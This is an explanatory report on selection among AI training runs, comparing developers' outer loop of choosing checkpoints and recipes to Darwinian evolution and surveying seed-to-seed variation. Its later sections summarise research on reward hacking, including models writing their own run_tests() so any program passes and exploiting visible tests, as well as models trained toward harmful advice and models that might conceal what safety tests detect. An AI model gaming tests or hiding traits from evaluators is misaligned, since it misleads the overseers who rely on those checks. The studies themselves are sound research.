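# Selection among AI training runs and inheritance between models

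## How models are trained, chosen and used to train their successors

AI developers usually train many versions of a model, most of them small or short-lived, keep those that score well and discard the rest. The released model then often helps make the next one by writing practice problems for it, filtering its training text or grading its answers. This matters to AI safety because repeated selection over generations of models may favor traits that nobody asked for. The process also somewhat resembles evolution by natural selection, and people have long argued over whether evolution can help predict what AI training will produce.

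Most of the models in this report are large language models, which are programs that take in text and compute a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word.

### Gradient descent

A language model computes its probabilities from a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The weights start out random, and the output is noise. Training changes the weights little by little.

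Each step starts from a batch of text. At every position the model assigns some probability to the token that actually comes next, and a formula called the loss turns these probabilities into one number, lower when the predictions are better. The usual formula is the negative logarithm of the probability. If the text reads "the capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.25, the loss at that position is 1.39; at a probability of 0.5 it would be 0.69. The training program then works out the slope of the loss for each weight, meaning how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone were slightly larger, and moves the weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

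new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

With a weight of 0.500, a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.001, the new weight is 0.498. This method, called gradient descent, updates all the weights at once, and the next batch starts from the new values. Working versions also smooth the slopes over recent steps. A training run repeats this step many times. In the main run behind Beam, a model from the company Reflection, the learning rate climbed to its peak over the first 3,547 updates. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts those updates at 0.75 percent of the run, which implies roughly 470,000 updates in all.

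### Terms for what surrounds a run

A training run is one execution of this procedure from a given start. Its *seed* is the number that fixes its random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, so the same run launched with two different seeds produces two different models. A *hyperparameter* is a setting chosen before training that gradient descent does not adjust, such as the learning rate in the formula above. The *recipe* is the whole set of instructions for a run, consisting of the code, the data mixture, the hyperparameters and the design of any rewards. For example, part of a recipe might specify three parts web pages to one part computer code and a particular learning rate.

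A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at some point in a run, for example after every thousandth update. If training is to resume from it, the file must also contain two sets of running averages of past slopes, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generator. For a model of 167 billion parameters, according to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the weights take up 621 gibibytes, each set of averages takes up the same amount, and the rest takes up almost no space. A checkpoint from the middle of a run is a poor substitute for a model trained to completion on the same amount of data. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained to completion on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same points in a run of 160 billion. The checkpoints did worse because they had missed the final phase, in which the learning rate falls.

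*Distillation* means training a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training twelve specialist models separately, each on its own domain, and then distilling them into one. The student wrote an answer to each prompt, and training pulled its probabilities at every token toward those of the specialist for that kind of prompt. *Synthetic data* is training data that a model generated. The Olmo team, for example, had a model write 100 similar problems for each of 7,500 problems in a public mathematics collection. Distillation and synthetic data overlap, since a student that trains on a stronger model's written answers is also imitating that model.

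A *held-out test* is one that developers use to judge a finished model but not to compute its weight updates. Its scores can still influence development. The Olmo team never used the benchmark scores it collected to compute weight updates, but it consulted them constantly when choosing data. It therefore set aside four more benchmarks and did not run them on the base model until after release. Test questions can also end up in training data. The team found complete sets of them copied into public training collections and removed them from the data for the later stages of base training.

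### One development cycle

Olmo 3 is a good worked example because Ettinger and colleagues published the intermediate checkpoints, the data and the failed attempts along with the result. The project was modest in scale. It took about 56 days on 1,024 processors to get from the start of training to the tests of the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the team estimates this cost $2.75 million. Larger developers disclose less, but the methods they do describe follow a similar order.

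Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, accounts for most of the cost of training, so developers make what decisions they can beforehand by testing options on small models that they later discard. To decide how much text to take from each topic, the Olmo team trained a swarm of models with 30 million parameters, about a thousandth of the final size. Each had a different blend of data, and the team's rule of thumb was to train five models for every category in the blend. The team used the results to fit equations that predict test performance from the blend, then solved for the best blend, which leaned heavily toward science and software. The team kept the percentages for that blend and did not develop the trial models further.

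Reflection did something similar for hyperparameters, sweeping through learning rates on small models, fitting a formula to the results and extrapolating to the full size. Under that formula, doubling the amount of training text lowers the best peak learning rate by about a fifth. The staff also tested every proposed change to the pretraining recipe on models ranging from about 300 million to 6 billion parameters. They took a change seriously only if it altered the computation needed to reach a given loss by more than 5 percent, since the random seed alone could produce smaller differences.

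The larger Olmo 3 model was then trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in a single run of about 45 days, with no other full-size candidate trained alongside it.

The team again chose among candidates in midtraining, a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens of selected text. For mathematics alone, it tested 25 data sources in 80 short runs. In each run, it continued training a partly trained model on a sample of the new data and checked whether the model's scores changed. Five of the sources were included in the final mixture. Meanwhile, the team ran five rounds of full-length rehearsals to test how the candidate sources worked in combination, and briefly trained the resulting models further to see whether the gains lasted. For the final midtraining, it ran the stage twice with different seeds and averaged the two sets of weights. The averaged model scored higher in mathematics than either of the original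 two, so the team used it for the next stage.

Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant or problem solver, and the team ran every stage several times. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate worked answers. The team did four runs in parallel for 36 hours, each with a different learning rate, and used test scores to narrow the candidates. Staff then asked the remaining checkpoints a set of informal questions, which they call "vibe tests". The team again chose a blend, this one of two checkpoints trained at different learning rates. The second stage trained the model to prefer the better of two answers, with another sweep over settings. The third was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to one problem, a checking program or another model scores them, and gradient descent makes the above-average answers more probable. After releasing Olmo 3,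 the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for 21 more days and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

Before release, developers also test for danger. Reflection rated Beam on the risks of biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyberattack, and brought in outside firms to attack it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) describes safety tests throughout training, including outside evaluations of an early snapshot, though most of the published results come from the final checkpoint. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.4 Thinking* describes a further check, in which staff took anonymized user conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, had the new model write its own last reply in each, and labeled the new replies automatically.

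Developers can then use a finished model to help build its successor, as the Olmo 3 team did with the previous generation, OLMo 2. The largest OLMo 2 chat model wrote exercises that the team inserted into long scientific documents. These documents made up about 16 percent of the data for the stage that taught Olmo 3 to handle long inputs. Fifty checkpoints from an OLMo 2 run helped the team identify benchmarks that were too noisy to rely on. The team also added a collection of mathematics text built for OLMo 2 to the new data mixture almost unchanged, and kept most of the old hyperparameters.

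Models from other families also contributed to Olmo 3. Google's Gemma 3 screened documents for personal information. QwQ and DeepSeek R1, two Chinese reasoning models, wrote many of the worked answers that Olmo 3 was trained to imitate, and Alibaba's Qwen3 graded Olmo 3's open-ended replies during reinforcement learning. A model trained this way inherits from many others, most of them made by other developers.

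### The inner loop and the outer loop

This cycle has two loops, one inside the other. The *inner loop* is gradient descent within a training run, which changes one model's weights from a given starting point, with a given seed and recipe. The *outer loop* is everything developers do between and around runs. They vary the set-up, compare the results, discard some and build on the rest. A *lineage* is a chain of models in which each passes its weights, outputs or recipe to the next.

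| | Inner loop | Outer loop |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The weights of one model | Data mixture, hyperparameters, reward design, seed, starting checkpoint |
| What guides the change | The slope of the loss for each weight | Test scores and staff judgment of whole models |
| Versions in play | One, overwritten at each step | Several, and in small trials often dozens |
| What carries over | The updated weights | Weights, generated text, or parts of the recipe |

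Most decisions clearly belong to either the inner loop or the outer loop. The inner loop determines how far to move a given weight after a given batch. The outer loop includes decisions about when to stop a run, which checkpoint to keep, whether to average two models and whether to release the result. Reinforcement learning belongs to the inner loop, though this is less obvious because it also compares candidates and favors the better ones. Its candidates are answers written by the same model, and the comparison ends in an ordinary update to that model's weights. The choice of which model grades the answers, and by what standard, is part of the recipe and belongs to the outer loop.

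The outer loop doesn't need a person at every step. The Olmo team used equations to choose its data blend, and software can search through hyperparameters unattended. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, an essay on artificial general intelligence, describes hyperparameter search as an outer loop around a learning algorithm. The essay argues that this doesn't justify the analogy with evolution, because the search adjusts only a handful of settings in an algorithm that people designed.

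### Evolution as a precedent

Arguments about AI risk have long compared training to evolution. Quintin Pope describes and rejects one common version in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. In that version, evolution slowly built human brains, and humans then gained abilities far faster than evolution could have supplied them, so gradient descent may likewise build something inside a model that gains abilities faster than gradient descent could supply them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect advanced AI to be catastrophic, use the comparison more cautiously in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They regard both processes as blind optimizers that shape the inside of a thing by its outward behavior. But natural selection had to fit everything it found into a genome of about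 750 megabytes, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly. Partly for this reason, they doubt that training would reproduce human honesty or friendship.

A more basic objection is that gradient descent changes a single set of weights, so there is no population whose members compete, die or fail to reproduce. This is hard to dispute as a description of the inner loop.

The outer loop, however, appears to have both. Eighty trial runs are candidates for five places in a data mixture, four checkpoints are candidates for the next stage's starting point, and those not chosen have few or no descendants. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) applies evolutionary theory to lineages of trained models, with explicit assumptions about heredity, variation and selection. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*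 (2026) applies population genetics to public collections of models. The largest of these collections had passed three million entries by 2026, most of them derived from a few common ancestors.

These are populations in the evolutionary sense if they meet Lewontin's conditions: variation, differences in survival or reproduction that depend on that variation, and inheritance. If the outer loop meets these conditions even in part, it matters which traits it favors, and whether discarding models that fail safety tests leaves developers with safe models or with models that conceal what the tests are meant to detect.

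## What counts as selection, and why gradient descent alone may not

### The conditions for natural selection

The usual short list of requirements for evolution by natural selection comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behavior.
2. Individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
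3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

A population evolves as long as all three conditions hold. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) describes this as perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory.

The list is permissive. Offspring may resemble their parents because of genes or culture, since Lewontin requires only a correlation between them. Resources needn't be scarce either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. The individuals needn't be alive. Lewontin writes that "any entities in nature that have variation, reproduction, and heritability may evolve", and his example is a test tube of RNA with a copying enzyme. Some miscopied molecules replicated faster than the original and took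 over the mixture. When the experimenters added a chemical that slows copying, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original doubled every 4.1.

Lewontin is strict about reproduction, however. He argues that the organic molecules produced by ordinary chemical reactions on the early Earth varied, but natural selection was impossible because no molecule served as a template for another, so there was no heredity. His 1985 restatement, which the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes, states the fitness condition only in terms of how many offspring each variant leaves.

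A later essay, *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* (Levins and Lewontin, 1983), draws a distinction that bears directly on training. In transformational change, every member of a collection changes during its own lifetime. Stars evolve this way, each passing through the same stages from birth to burning out. Lamarck supposed that giraffes did too, with each one stretching its neck and passing the gain to its young. In variational change, individual members don't change, but they differ from one another, and the proportions of the different types shift. Darwin's theory is variational, and Levins and Lewontin knew of no other historical process with this form.

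George Price, a population geneticist, defined selection more broadly in "The Nature of Selection", published posthumously in 1995. *The Nature and Units of Social Selection* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) restates his definition as a process in which an earlier set of things gives way to a later set, every member of the later set sufficiently resembles some member of the earlier one, and the numbers in the later set depend on how the members' properties fared in their environment. This definition covers two different cases. If a wolverine eats the slowest reindeer in a herd, the average speed rises although no reindeer has become faster. Price called this subset selection. If the fast survivors then breed, and their calves vary, the herd may come to include speeds that no earlier reindeer had. Hodgson and Knudsen call this generative selection.

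Each round of subset selection leaves fewer members and less variation, until at most one member remains. Generative selection can continue indefinitely because imperfect copying keeps producing new variants. A developer who keeps one of four checkpoints and deletes the other three has carried out subset selection. To select again, the developer has to build new, varied models from the surviving checkpoint.

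### The argument that gradient descent is not Darwinian

Hodgson and Knudsen also distinguish selection from the changes an individual goes through as it develops or experiments. Selection changes the make-up of a population while its members keep their properties. Gradient descent instead changes the properties of a single model, the population's only member.

The full argument against calling gradient descent Darwinian rests on four claims about the inner loop. Training works on one weight vector (a complete list of weights), makes no copies of it, and discards no rivals. It also calculates each change from the slope of the loss, whereas mutations in evolution arise without regard to their usefulness. All four claims are roughly true, but they matter to different degrees.

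Developers ordinarily train a language model by updating a single weight vector, but other methods use populations. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025) describes several in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*. One of them, CMA-ES, draws a set of variants around a current best guess, ranks them by performance and moves the guess toward the best of them. Others run gradient descent in many agents at once and occasionally replace a weak agent with a copy of a strong one.

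Gradient descent alone doesn't make copies of a model and select among them. A large run spreads its work over many processors, but they all contribute to one shared update. Saved checkpoints are copies in the everyday sense, but gradient descent never compares them.

Reinforcement learning complicates the claim that gradient descent has no discarded rivals, because the model's answers to a problem compete. But bad answers also affect the next version of the weights, by pushing them in the opposite direction from good ones. An animal that dies before reproducing has no such influence on the next generation.

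Gradient descent differs most sharply from biological evolution in computing its changes from the slope. Levins and Lewontin explain that mutations are called "random" because the organism and its surroundings do not influence the forces that produce them, not because they have no cause. A gradient update is not random in this sense, because the training program uses the data to work out which change would help. Yet Lewontin's three principles do not concern the source of variation. A breeder who could order useful mutations from a catalogue would still be practicing selection if she then bred only from her best animals. Reinforcement learning also makes the contrast less sharp, because the training program cannot calculate the slope of the expected reward directly from a formula. It has to estimate the slope from answers that the model has tried and a grader has scored.

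The argument therefore depends on there being no population, and doesn't need the claim about blindness. With only one member, there are no proportions to shift, and no member can leave more descendants than another.

### The replicator equation

Mathematics supplies a serious objection. Biologists describe how the shares of competing types change with a formula called the replicator equation:

change in p_i per unit of time = p_i × (f_i − mean f)

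Here p_i is the share of type i in the population, f_i is its fitness, and mean f is the average fitness, weighted by the shares. A type's share grows in proportion to its current size when its fitness is above average, and shrinks when its fitness is below average.

The same formula turns up in a learner that has no population at all. Suppose a program chooses among a fixed set of options, each with its own average reward r_i. It stores an adjustable score s_i for each option and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

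p_i = e^(s_i) ÷ (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + …)

If learning raises each score at some rate u_i, the probabilities respond in a simple way. The logarithm of p_i is s_i minus a term common to all the options, and differentiating it gives

change in p_i per unit of time = p_i × (u_i − mean u)

To raise the program's average reward, ordinary gradient ascent, which is gradient descent with the sign reversed, changes each score in proportion to the slope of the average reward, which is p_i × (r_i − mean r). The natural gradient is a variant that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the scores. This cancels the factor p_i, so each score rises at the rate r_i, apart from a constant added to all the scores, which doesn't affect the softmax probabilities. Replacing u_i with r_i, we find that each probability changes at the rate p_i × (r_i − mean r). This is exactly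 the replicator equation, with reward as fitness and probability as share.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that the natural gradient matches replicator dynamics exactly, while the ordinary gradient matches them closely but not exactly. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) uses the correspondence to derive a learning rule for neural networks. In a small example that shows how close the two versions are, the average reward is 1.9.

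| Option | Probability | Reward | Rate of change, natural gradient | Rate of change, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | −0.450 | −0.159 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | +0.030 | +0.049 |
| C | 0.20 | 4 | +0.420 | +0.110 |

Both rules take probability from A and give most of it to C, but the ordinary gradient is slower to promote a good option that is still rare. Under the replicator equation, the ratio between the probabilities of two options with equal rewards never changes. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under the ordinary gradient, if two options tie for the best reward, the one that started out more probable keeps pulling further ahead. An early accident can therefore decide which of two equally good options wins.

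The exact match requires a fixed set of options, a separate score for each, constant rewards and very small steps. Language models don't meet these conditions. All their possible answers share the same weights, so an update that changes the probability of one answer also affects others. Evolving populations don't always follow a gradient either. *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (2020) notes that the replicator equation is a form of gradient ascent only in special cases. In a population playing rock-paper-scissors, for example, each strategy's success depends on how common the others are, and the strategies' shares of the population can cycle endlessly without climbing a gradient.

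### One formula for learning and selection

Frank extends the comparison to nearly all learning algorithms. He begins with the Price equation, an identity that splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to changing frequencies and a part due to changes in the members themselves. From it he derives

change in average parameters = M × f + b + noise

The force f is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter or trait. The metric M is a table of numbers that sets how far a given force moves the average in each direction. In a biological population, M records how much the members differ in each trait and how the traits vary together. In plain gradient descent, M is the learning rate, which is the same in every direction. The bias b covers influences such as momentum, the tendency of some training methods to keep moving in their previous direction.

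Frank gets from a population to a single network by taking a limit in which the population's members become nearly identical. In that limit, the statistical slope of fitness across the members becomes an ordinary gradient at a point, and the formula for the average becomes a formula for one weight vector. Natural selection, Newton's method and Adam (a widely used version of gradient descent) all fit the same template.

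This shows a real but limited similarity. Frank writes that the law is not an empirical hypothesis and calls it "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts". His notation also makes it easy to see where the two processes differ. A population can respond to selection only in directions in which its members already differ. If longer necks would help but all the giraffes have necks of the same length, the entry for neck length in M is zero and selection can't lengthen them. Selection also reduces variation as the better variants take over, so progress slows until mutation restores it. Gradient descent has neither problem, because it can move in any direction that has a slope without needing variation, the first ingredient on Lewontin's list.

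### Competition inside one network

Some researchers look for the missing population inside the network. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied small networks learning modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so nine plus five is two on a twelve-hour clock. These networks learn to represent the numbers as points around circles, each with its own frequency. Traces of many circles are present before training, but only a few remain at the end. The circles with the strongest initial signals and gradients were most likely to survive, and networks with more room to represent each number kept more circles. Equations inspired by ecologists' models of interacting species described the rise and fall of the circles well.

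Barzdukas and colleagues have since produced a similar effect in language models, this time with whole patterns of behavior. They used a one-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 and 375 multiple-choice questions. Each question came in two forms, identical except for a label, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". They wrote responses for two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. After training to imitate an equal mixture of the two, the model answered as each about half the time. They then applied reinforcement learning to A-labeled questions only, rewarding correct answers regardless of name.

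The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A-labeled questions rose from 40 to 63 percent, close to the original Gemma's 65 percent. On the same questions with a B label, its accuracy fell from 40 percent to zero. When the team trained on the B label instead, Bob became dominant. So the reward mostly changed which of two existing behaviors the model displayed, and had little effect on its abilities. The researchers planted both characters, and they caution that natural failures may look quite different. Still, the result is good evidence that something close to selection can happen within a single run. The behavioral selection model, an argument about what motives AI systems will acquire, relies on a similar idea.

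Biology has precedents for selection inside an individual. Lewontin's examples include tumors, in which fast-dividing cells crowd out normal ones, and the mold *Aspergillus*, in which selection inside the cell can oppose selection between organisms. A mutant particle outbreeds the normal kind within a cell, but a mold that carries only the mutant dies. Alice is in a similar position, because she wins inside the training run but a developer who tested the finished model on B-labeled questions would discard it.

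Unlike tumor cells, which divide into daughter cells that can differ from their parents, the circles and Alice do not reproduce. A circle that gains strength during training is still the same circle, and Alice has no offspring when her probability reaches one. In Price's terms, both cases are subset selection, because training narrows down several candidates that were there at the start.

### Sorting without offspring

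The replicator equation can't show that gradient descent involves reproduction, because it also holds for many things that don't reproduce. Frank shows that Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising beliefs in light of evidence, has the same form, with likelihood in place of fitness. A detective's growing confidence in one theory of a crime follows similar arithmetic, but the theories don't reproduce. *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) writes the equation for the probabilities that a language model gives to possible next tokens, and tokens don't reproduce either.

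The equation also doesn't explain how new types arise. If a type's share is zero, the right-hand side is zero too, so the type can never appear. Biologists have to add a separate term for mutation. Gradient descent on a real network does produce new abilities, but it does so by altering the one network, which is transformational change. Training therefore resembles selection only where it sorts what is already present.

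A better comparison for a training run may be the growth of a single organism. Dalla Riva, who treats whole trained models as the organisms, calls gradient descent within a run "developmental optimisation". This fits Levins and Lewontin's account of development, which describes an animal as the product of genes, surroundings, timing and chance, and rejects the idea that it simply unfolds from its genes. Normal fruit flies grow about 1,100 cells in each eye at 15°C and 750 at 30°C. In some strains, a heat shock changes the pattern of veins in the wing if it comes during a critical four-hour period. The left and right sides of a fly often have different numbers of bristles, although both have the same genes and grew in the same vial. A training run's recipe, data order and random seed are rough counterparts to all these influences.

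Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, draw nearly the opposite comparison. They liken machine learning to the Modern Synthesis, the twentieth-century theory that combined Darwin with genetics and explained evolution as slow statistical change in populations. They object that training adjusts many uniform units toward the lowest average error, without the internal organization that development gives an animal. The two comparisons are compatible because Erden and Faltings are describing how the adjustments work, while Dalla Riva is asking what reproduces. Nothing reproduces within a training run.

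### What an outer loop would have to supply

An outer loop could fill this gap without blind mutation, scarce resources or anything like a gene. It could also pass on what a model learned during training. Hodgson and Knudsen's definitions explicitly allow such "Lamarckian" inheritance, in which offspring receive traits that their parents acquired.

The learned weights would not have to survive either. Frank distinguishes systems that pass on what was learned from systems that pass on only the starting point. His example of the second kind is a simplified version of a model by the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan. Each individual inherits a string of 20 ones and zeros, and only one of the roughly one million possible strings, the target, succeeds. During its life an individual flips some of its digits at random. If it hits the target, it leaves more offspring, which inherit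 the original string without the changes. Strings that start near the target hit it more often, so selection can gradually move the population closer. Without the flips, every string except the target would do equally badly, and selection could not favor the closer ones. Similarly, a developer who deletes every trial model but keeps the best recipe may still be letting recipes evolve.

Four things are missing from gradient descent, and an outer loop would have to supply them all:

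- **A population.** Several whole models, or several recipes for making them, must exist as alternatives and differ in ways that affect how they behave. When a developer trains only one full-size candidate, as the Olmo team did in the main pretraining run for its larger model, there is no such population at that stage.
- **Unequal succession that depends on those differences.** Some models must contribute more than others to later models, and their traits must be the reason. If an avalanche kills reindeer at random, the average speed of the herd may change, but speed had nothing to do with who survived. A checkpoint that wins because of a lucky test score is a similar case.
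- **Inheritance.** Whatever set a successful model apart must reappear, at least in part, in the models that developers build from it, whether it travels through weights, generated text or the recipe.
- **Fresh variation in every round.** Lewontin's list takes variation for granted, but choosing uses it up. Unless the descendants of the chosen model differ from it and from one another, the process is subset selection and ends when one candidate is left.

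## How much training runs differ from one another

Developers can produce candidates for selection by changing the random seed, saving several checkpoints from one run, or changing the recipe, chiefly its hyperparameters and data mixture. Runs that reach the same loss often differ a good deal, mainly in traits that the loss does not measure, so developers can still select among them.

### Underspecification

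D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Those models may still behave differently on other data. Because the pipeline does not distinguish between them, an arbitrary choice such as the random seed can determine which one the developer gets.

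A model with two weights shows the mechanism. Suppose it predicts a quantity as w₁ × a + w₂ × b, and the right answer is always a. In every training example, a and b happen to be equal, so any two weights that add up to 1 give zero loss. The slope of the loss is the same for both weights, so gradient descent moves them by equal amounts and never changes the difference between them. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), and a run that starts at (−0.1, 0.3) ends at (0.3, 0.7). No held-out test drawn from the same data can distinguish the two resulting models, but on an example where a is 1 and b is 0, the first predicts 0.7 and the second predicts 0.3.

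D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with defects that the training data makes unavoidable. One skin-cancer classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks predicted the diagnosis, so any model with the best possible score would have used them, whatever its seed. When the pipeline is underspecified, retraining with a new seed can produce a different defect or none. The team found underspecification in every application it examined, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

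*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports an extreme example. The researchers fine-tuned one pretrained copy of BERT, an older language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning is a short period of further training on a particular task. The runs differed only in the starting weights of a small output layer and in the order of the training examples. On new examples similar to those used in fine-tuning, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. But on pairs in which the subject and object trade places, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent, where guessing would give 50. The worst models behaved as if a sentence always follows from another made of the same words.

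Results in that second test were reasonably consistent across seeds in five of the six broad categories. The seed had a large effect only in the sixth, where it seems to have produced two distinct kinds of model. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes follow-up work that found the models that used grammar and those that used the shortcut in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Further training on the same data would be unlikely to turn one kind into the other.

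Smaller differences in score need more caution. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a different task. The smaller model's error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points across runs, but the estimated figure with an unlimited supply of test questions was 0.21. Most of the apparent variation came from which questions were in the test. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation came from real differences between runs.

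### Seeds

McCoy's 100 models shared one pretrained starting point. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) repeated the pretraining, releasing 25 versions of BERT trained from different seeds. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) did the same for models that predict the next token, as current chatbots do. They assembled ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy hardly depended on the seed. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers, and in both the loss had jumped suddenly during training. But two models with the same score often got different questions right. Agreement on individual answers between runs of the same size reached about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

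Seeds matter more for abilities that a model can only just learn. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) gave a Qwen model with half a billion parameters fresh random weights in its last layers, then retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up a tenth of the mixture, the results fell into two clusters. One cluster scored near zero because those models never learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored 25 percent or more, which is at least as good as guessing. Nearly every run failed with half as many questions, and every run succeeded with more than twice as many. A version three times the size had no failing cluster when questions made up a tenth of the mixture. A larger model may therefore vary less on any given skill, though it could still vary on harder ones.

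Misaligned behavior can vary widely between seeds even in a large model. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a 120-billion-parameter model for harmful advice, and tested ways of confining the harm to a specially labeled training context. In one version of the experiment, they also rewarded the model for following precise formatting instructions. Instruction following improved steadily and by similar amounts in every run, but the harmful behavior began at very different times. Under all but one of the main methods, it spread beyond the labeled context in at least one run. The team warns that its misalignment averages combine qualitatively different outcomes.

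In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times on 59,107 worked examples of reasoning in Greek, changing only the seed. They found that the model's abilities varied between runs while its conduct stayed largely the same.

| Seed | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on logic | Answers missing the requested format | Greek share of letters in the reasoning |
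|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 56.2% | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7% | 35.6% | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4% | 54.0% | 3% | 100% |

The 7.7-point gap in overall accuracy was larger than the effect of any change the researchers had made to the data or the recipe. They calculate that they would have needed about 11 seeds per version to detect even their largest effect reliably. The language of the reasoning did not vary at all. Every training example contained Greek reasoning, so the loss pushed the model toward Greek at almost every token but affected benchmark accuracy only indirectly. This suggests that runs turn out alike in what training directly enforces and vary more in other abilities and habits.

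### Checkpoints within a run

A single run also offers alternatives, because the developer can keep an earlier checkpoint instead of the last one. Checkpoints from late in pretraining differ little. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that scores on a science benchmark spanned a range of 1.7 percentage points among the final 30 checkpoints of models with one billion parameters. They also trained ten such models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. The benchmarks whose scores varied most between late checkpoints were largely those that varied most between runs. Developers can therefore use the late checkpoints of one run to gauge how much a score would change with a new seed, without training more models.

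Checkpoints can differ much more during reinforcement learning, where a model may start *reward hacking*, or earning its reward through a loophole without doing the task properly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models against biased graders, including one biased toward self-praise. In several settings, the biased score kept rising after a particular step while a clean score leveled off or fell. In two others, no hacking appeared. Some of the hacking models lost little on a general benchmark, so a developer who compared checkpoints only on that benchmark could have missed the change. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that a version of Qwen3 exploited visible tests in 3 percent of its programming answers after fine-tuning and in 17 percent after reinforcement learning.

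The largest collection of such runs comes from *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), which recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs under 33 recipes. In most of them, the prompt told the model that a function called run_tests() would check its program but did not supply the function, so the model could write its own version that passed any program. *SimHack* defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit this loophole. How often a model exploited it before training was a poor predictor of the onset.

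Repeating a recipe with new seeds also moved the onset. For each of eight recipes, the researchers split ten runs into two groups of five and used the median onset in one group to predict the median in the other. These predictions were off by 24 percent on average. Of two checkpoints from the same step of the same recipe, one can therefore be before its onset and the other after.

### Hyperparameters and data mixtures

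Changes to the training recipe can also affect how well a model performs after fine-tuning while leaving its pretraining loss about the same. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a hyperparameter that controls how strongly training shrinks the weights toward zero. Some had similar pretraining loss but different accuracy after fine-tuning, and the setting with the lowest loss did not always lead to the best final model.

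Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found a hidden difference of this kind in safety behavior. They took a partly trained model with a billion parameters and continued its pretraining in six branches, each with a different source of text for the last 500 million tokens, or about 1 percent of the training text so far. After identical fine-tuning, the branches were within about a point of one another on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability. They then gave every branch the same further training on pairs of better and worse answers. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the branch that had ended on ordinary web text and by 24.0 points in the one that had ended on safety-related text.

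A developer testing the fine-tuned models would have had no reason to prefer one over another. The difference also depended on timing, since safety text earlier in pretraining did not protect the refusals. The effect nearly vanished when the final stretch was a few hundredths of a percent as long as the earlier training, so a much larger pretraining run would probably need a correspondingly longer final stretch to show it.

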